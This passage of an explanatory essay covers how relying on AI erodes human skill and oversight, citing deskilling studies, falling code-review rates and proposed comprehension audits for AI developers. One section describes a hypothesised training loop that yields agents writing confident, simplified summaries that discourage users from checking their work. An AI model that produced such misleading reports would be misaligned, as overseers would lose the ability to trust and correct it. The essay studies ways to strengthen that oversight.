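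Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints later did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions. Someone who approves an agent's finished work is more like the people who asked for solutions, unless they also ask how it works.

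### Doctors before and after AI

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied whether endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) lost an existing skill after their centres introduced AI. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

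*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, with a plausible range from 16 to 105.

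The result is worrying because these were experienced doctors and the drop appeared within three months. But the researchers did not randomly choose which examinations used AI. If the doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, their detection rate without AI would have fallen even with no loss of skill. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

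A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

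| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was also higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but almost no change remained once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

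Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. That would reassure a hospital that can switch the AI off, but an overseer works with the system every day, as the Polish doctors did. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI very little, since it didn't improve their results.

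In both countries, the doctors still performed every examination themselves. A fraud manager who stops seeing payments gives up much more practice than they did, so she may lose more skill. But none of these studies followed people who moved from handling cases to setting rules, so they don't show how much worse her rules would be.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents, summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer", and says that current agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to check them while doing their own work. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, and approval fatigue adds to the problem.

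The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which encourage the next user to read even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens, but a developer could find out by checking whether approved actions were correct.

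The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" overstates the evidence, much of which comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an agent. Reviewers get useful practice when they read carefully and later learn whether they were right. They probably lose skill when they approve work without reading it or never learn the outcome.

Some proposed remedies are for developers, who could design agents to have users record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, to ask users at a risky step what evidence would change their mind, and to group related actions so that users can judge them together. Organisations that use agents could limit the length of sessions, have people regularly do the task without AI, and rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. They could also plant known errors, and give anyone who misses one a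 break, a different task or more training. People should not grant approvals that benefit them.

Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures, as planted errors do, would make operators distrust it. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that some errors are tests and identifying each one immediately afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long reviewers take, or how often they object, is a form of workplace surveillance. It could also backfire, since a reviewer who knows that her manager measures reading time can leave the page open longer. The paper doesn't test whether the remedies work together, so an organisation should first try them on a small scale and count how many errors its reviewers catch.

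### What review comments reveal

Software projects leave some evidence of whether people still read an AI system's work, which is otherwise hard to observe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of the later period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI.

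Human reviewers left fewer comments on particular lines of code. Per 1,000 changed lines, these comments fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with no detected AI, and to 36% for those with detected AI. The decline was similar in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects with lax habits don't explain it.

Part of the fall comes from larger pull requests. The paper's totals make it possible to work out their average size and the number of comments on each one that a person reviewed:

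| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 changed lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter. If reviewers leave roughly one comment on each change, whatever its length, the number of comments per line falls as changes get longer. That may still be a problem, because a longer change usually has more places for a mistake. But the line count includes automatically generated files, which reviewers have good reason to skip.

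The share of pull requests that got any human review stayed close to 80% where the researchers detected no AI. The share was lower where they detected AI, but the gap disappeared when they gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The clearest decline was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024. By June 2026, they reviewed 20% overall and 44% in projects that were active throughout the period.

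Comments are also a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add, or comment only on a misspelt name. An automated reviewer may already have found the simple mistakes, which leaves fewer for people to mention. Comments also don't show whether the person who submitted the code understands it. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures only as a reason to look more closely. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Neither one researcher's statement nor public code collections can show what a whole company does.

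### An oral exam for developers

Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose asking the people responsible directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors select a "contribution", a piece of research or engineering with one purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its model. A contribution may include many pull requests or the results of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors can choose one at random, because it is important, or because reviewers have stopped commenting on it. They study it without telling the team.

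The team then meets the auditors at short notice for up to about ninety minutes, in a session that resembles an oral thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors ask how the system works, why the team built it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. At least one team member must have an adequate answer to each important question. Nobody has to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, because the field understands that poorly.

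The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team has repaired the gap and the auditors have confirmed the repair. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. The auditors may not blame individuals, and managers may not use the result in performance reviews.

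In an invented example in the paper, a team has built a program that tests versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens if a test stops early, he says the program leaves that version out. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the others, so a version could win on tests it never completed. The team fails because no one in the room knew this, even though a person had reviewed every pull request.

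A second hypothetical team passes even though its engineer discarded an odd result without good reason. It passes because she understands what she did and can discuss the mistake. A pass therefore shows that people know their system, but it doesn't show that the system is safe, so companies would still need tests and safety cases.

### Cost, rehearsal and the missing trial

The proposed trial of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to give auditors access and introduce them to the work. A large AI company could easily manage this, at around 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. But if there were 1,000 contributions a quarter, auditing them all would take about 90 full-time auditors, and few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise.

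Samples this small can reliably reveal only widespread ignorance. If a tenth of all contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the auditors would find no failures about a third of the time.

The larger burden is pausing releases after failed audits, which the estimate leaves out because the trial wouldn't impose any pauses. If one audit in ten failed and each failure delayed a release by two weeks, 22 audits would cause about two delays a quarter. A company worried about its competitors would then have a reason to choose lenient auditors, as it does with other evaluators.

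A team could also rehearse. An AI system can explain unfamiliar code quickly, and a team that fears a delay will study hard even if managers promise not to blame anyone. The short notice and follow-up questions make rehearsing harder. Auditors can also look for records from when the team approved the work. They might ask the team to predict the effect of changing a setting and then test the prediction, since memorised explanations help little with a new case.

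It would help if engineers prepared for an audit. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who had the assistant write code and then asked it questions about that code scored highest. If expecting an audit led engineers to do the same before they approved a change, the audit would achieve much of its purpose before it took place. Preparing only the night before helps less, because by then other people may have built on a mistake in the code.

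No AI company has tried these audits yet, and the proposed trial might not settle whether they work. If every team passed, the teams might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the trial's results wouldn't show which. One way to find out would be to question some engineers about a contribution they had never worked on and had one evening to study. If they passed too, the audit would be measuring how well people prepare.

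### Working some cases by hand

A simpler remedy is to have the people who design and assess a system regularly decide some cases themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. At the bank, the five people who set and test the filter could each decide 100 payments a week, each on a different weekday, without seeing the filter's score. At two minutes per payment, this would take each of them three hours and 20 minutes a week.

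Fraud is rare, so a random sample of 100 payments would usually contain none, and staff would mostly practise approving. The bank should add payments that the filter blocked and payments that customers later disputed.

Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists kept doing some examinations without AI, much as this remedy recommends, and still found fewer adenomas. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't learn of it, so she can't correct her habits. The bank's staff should therefore commit to an answer before they see the filter's score and the investigation's findings. These comparisons would also reveal errors in the filter. No study in this section shows how many cases a week are enough, so the bank would have to track whether its staff stay accurate.

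New staff need more than a few hours of practice a week because they have no existing skill to maintain. A benefits agency could have future policy staff spend their first six months deciding claims and phoning claimants. An engineer could build a small part of a system without AI before supervising agents that build the rest. This slows people down at first, and managers under pressure will want to skip it, especially while experienced colleagues can still make up for the skills new staff lack. Bainbridge points out that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise.

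### Governing through specialists and tests

People already govern machines they couldn't build or operate. An airline's directors can't repair an engine, and no single engineer understands a whole airliner. The directors rely on specialists who each understand a part, and on tests of the finished aircraft. Those who favor moving people to design and assessment can argue that the same arrangement is enough for AI, and that a manager doesn't have to read payments herself if she employs people who understand them.

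This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every decision-maker know every detail. The comprehension audit doesn't require this either, since only the team as a whole has to be able to answer its questions. But the reply holds only if the specialists exist and keep their skills. The United States makes nuclear reactor operators pass examinations for this reason. If the engineers who are supposed to understand a system have also stopped reading its code, the manager is relying on people who know little more than she does. Specialists must also ask the right questions, which Knight Capital's staff didn't do when they reviewed its trading controls.

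Tests can replace some of this understanding. A crash test shows whether a car protects its passengers, even if the tester can't explain the shape of each part. Tests work best when anyone can see whether the result is right. But no instrument can measure whether the city wrongly refused a family housing benefit, so somebody has to find out what the family earned, who lived in the flat and why a letter went unanswered before the city can check the software's decision.

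A few skilled caseworkers could do this for a sample of applications, so the city doesn't need people to read all 100,000. But if it lets all of these caseworkers go, its managers can no longer check whether the error rate is accurate and will have to take the software's results on trust.
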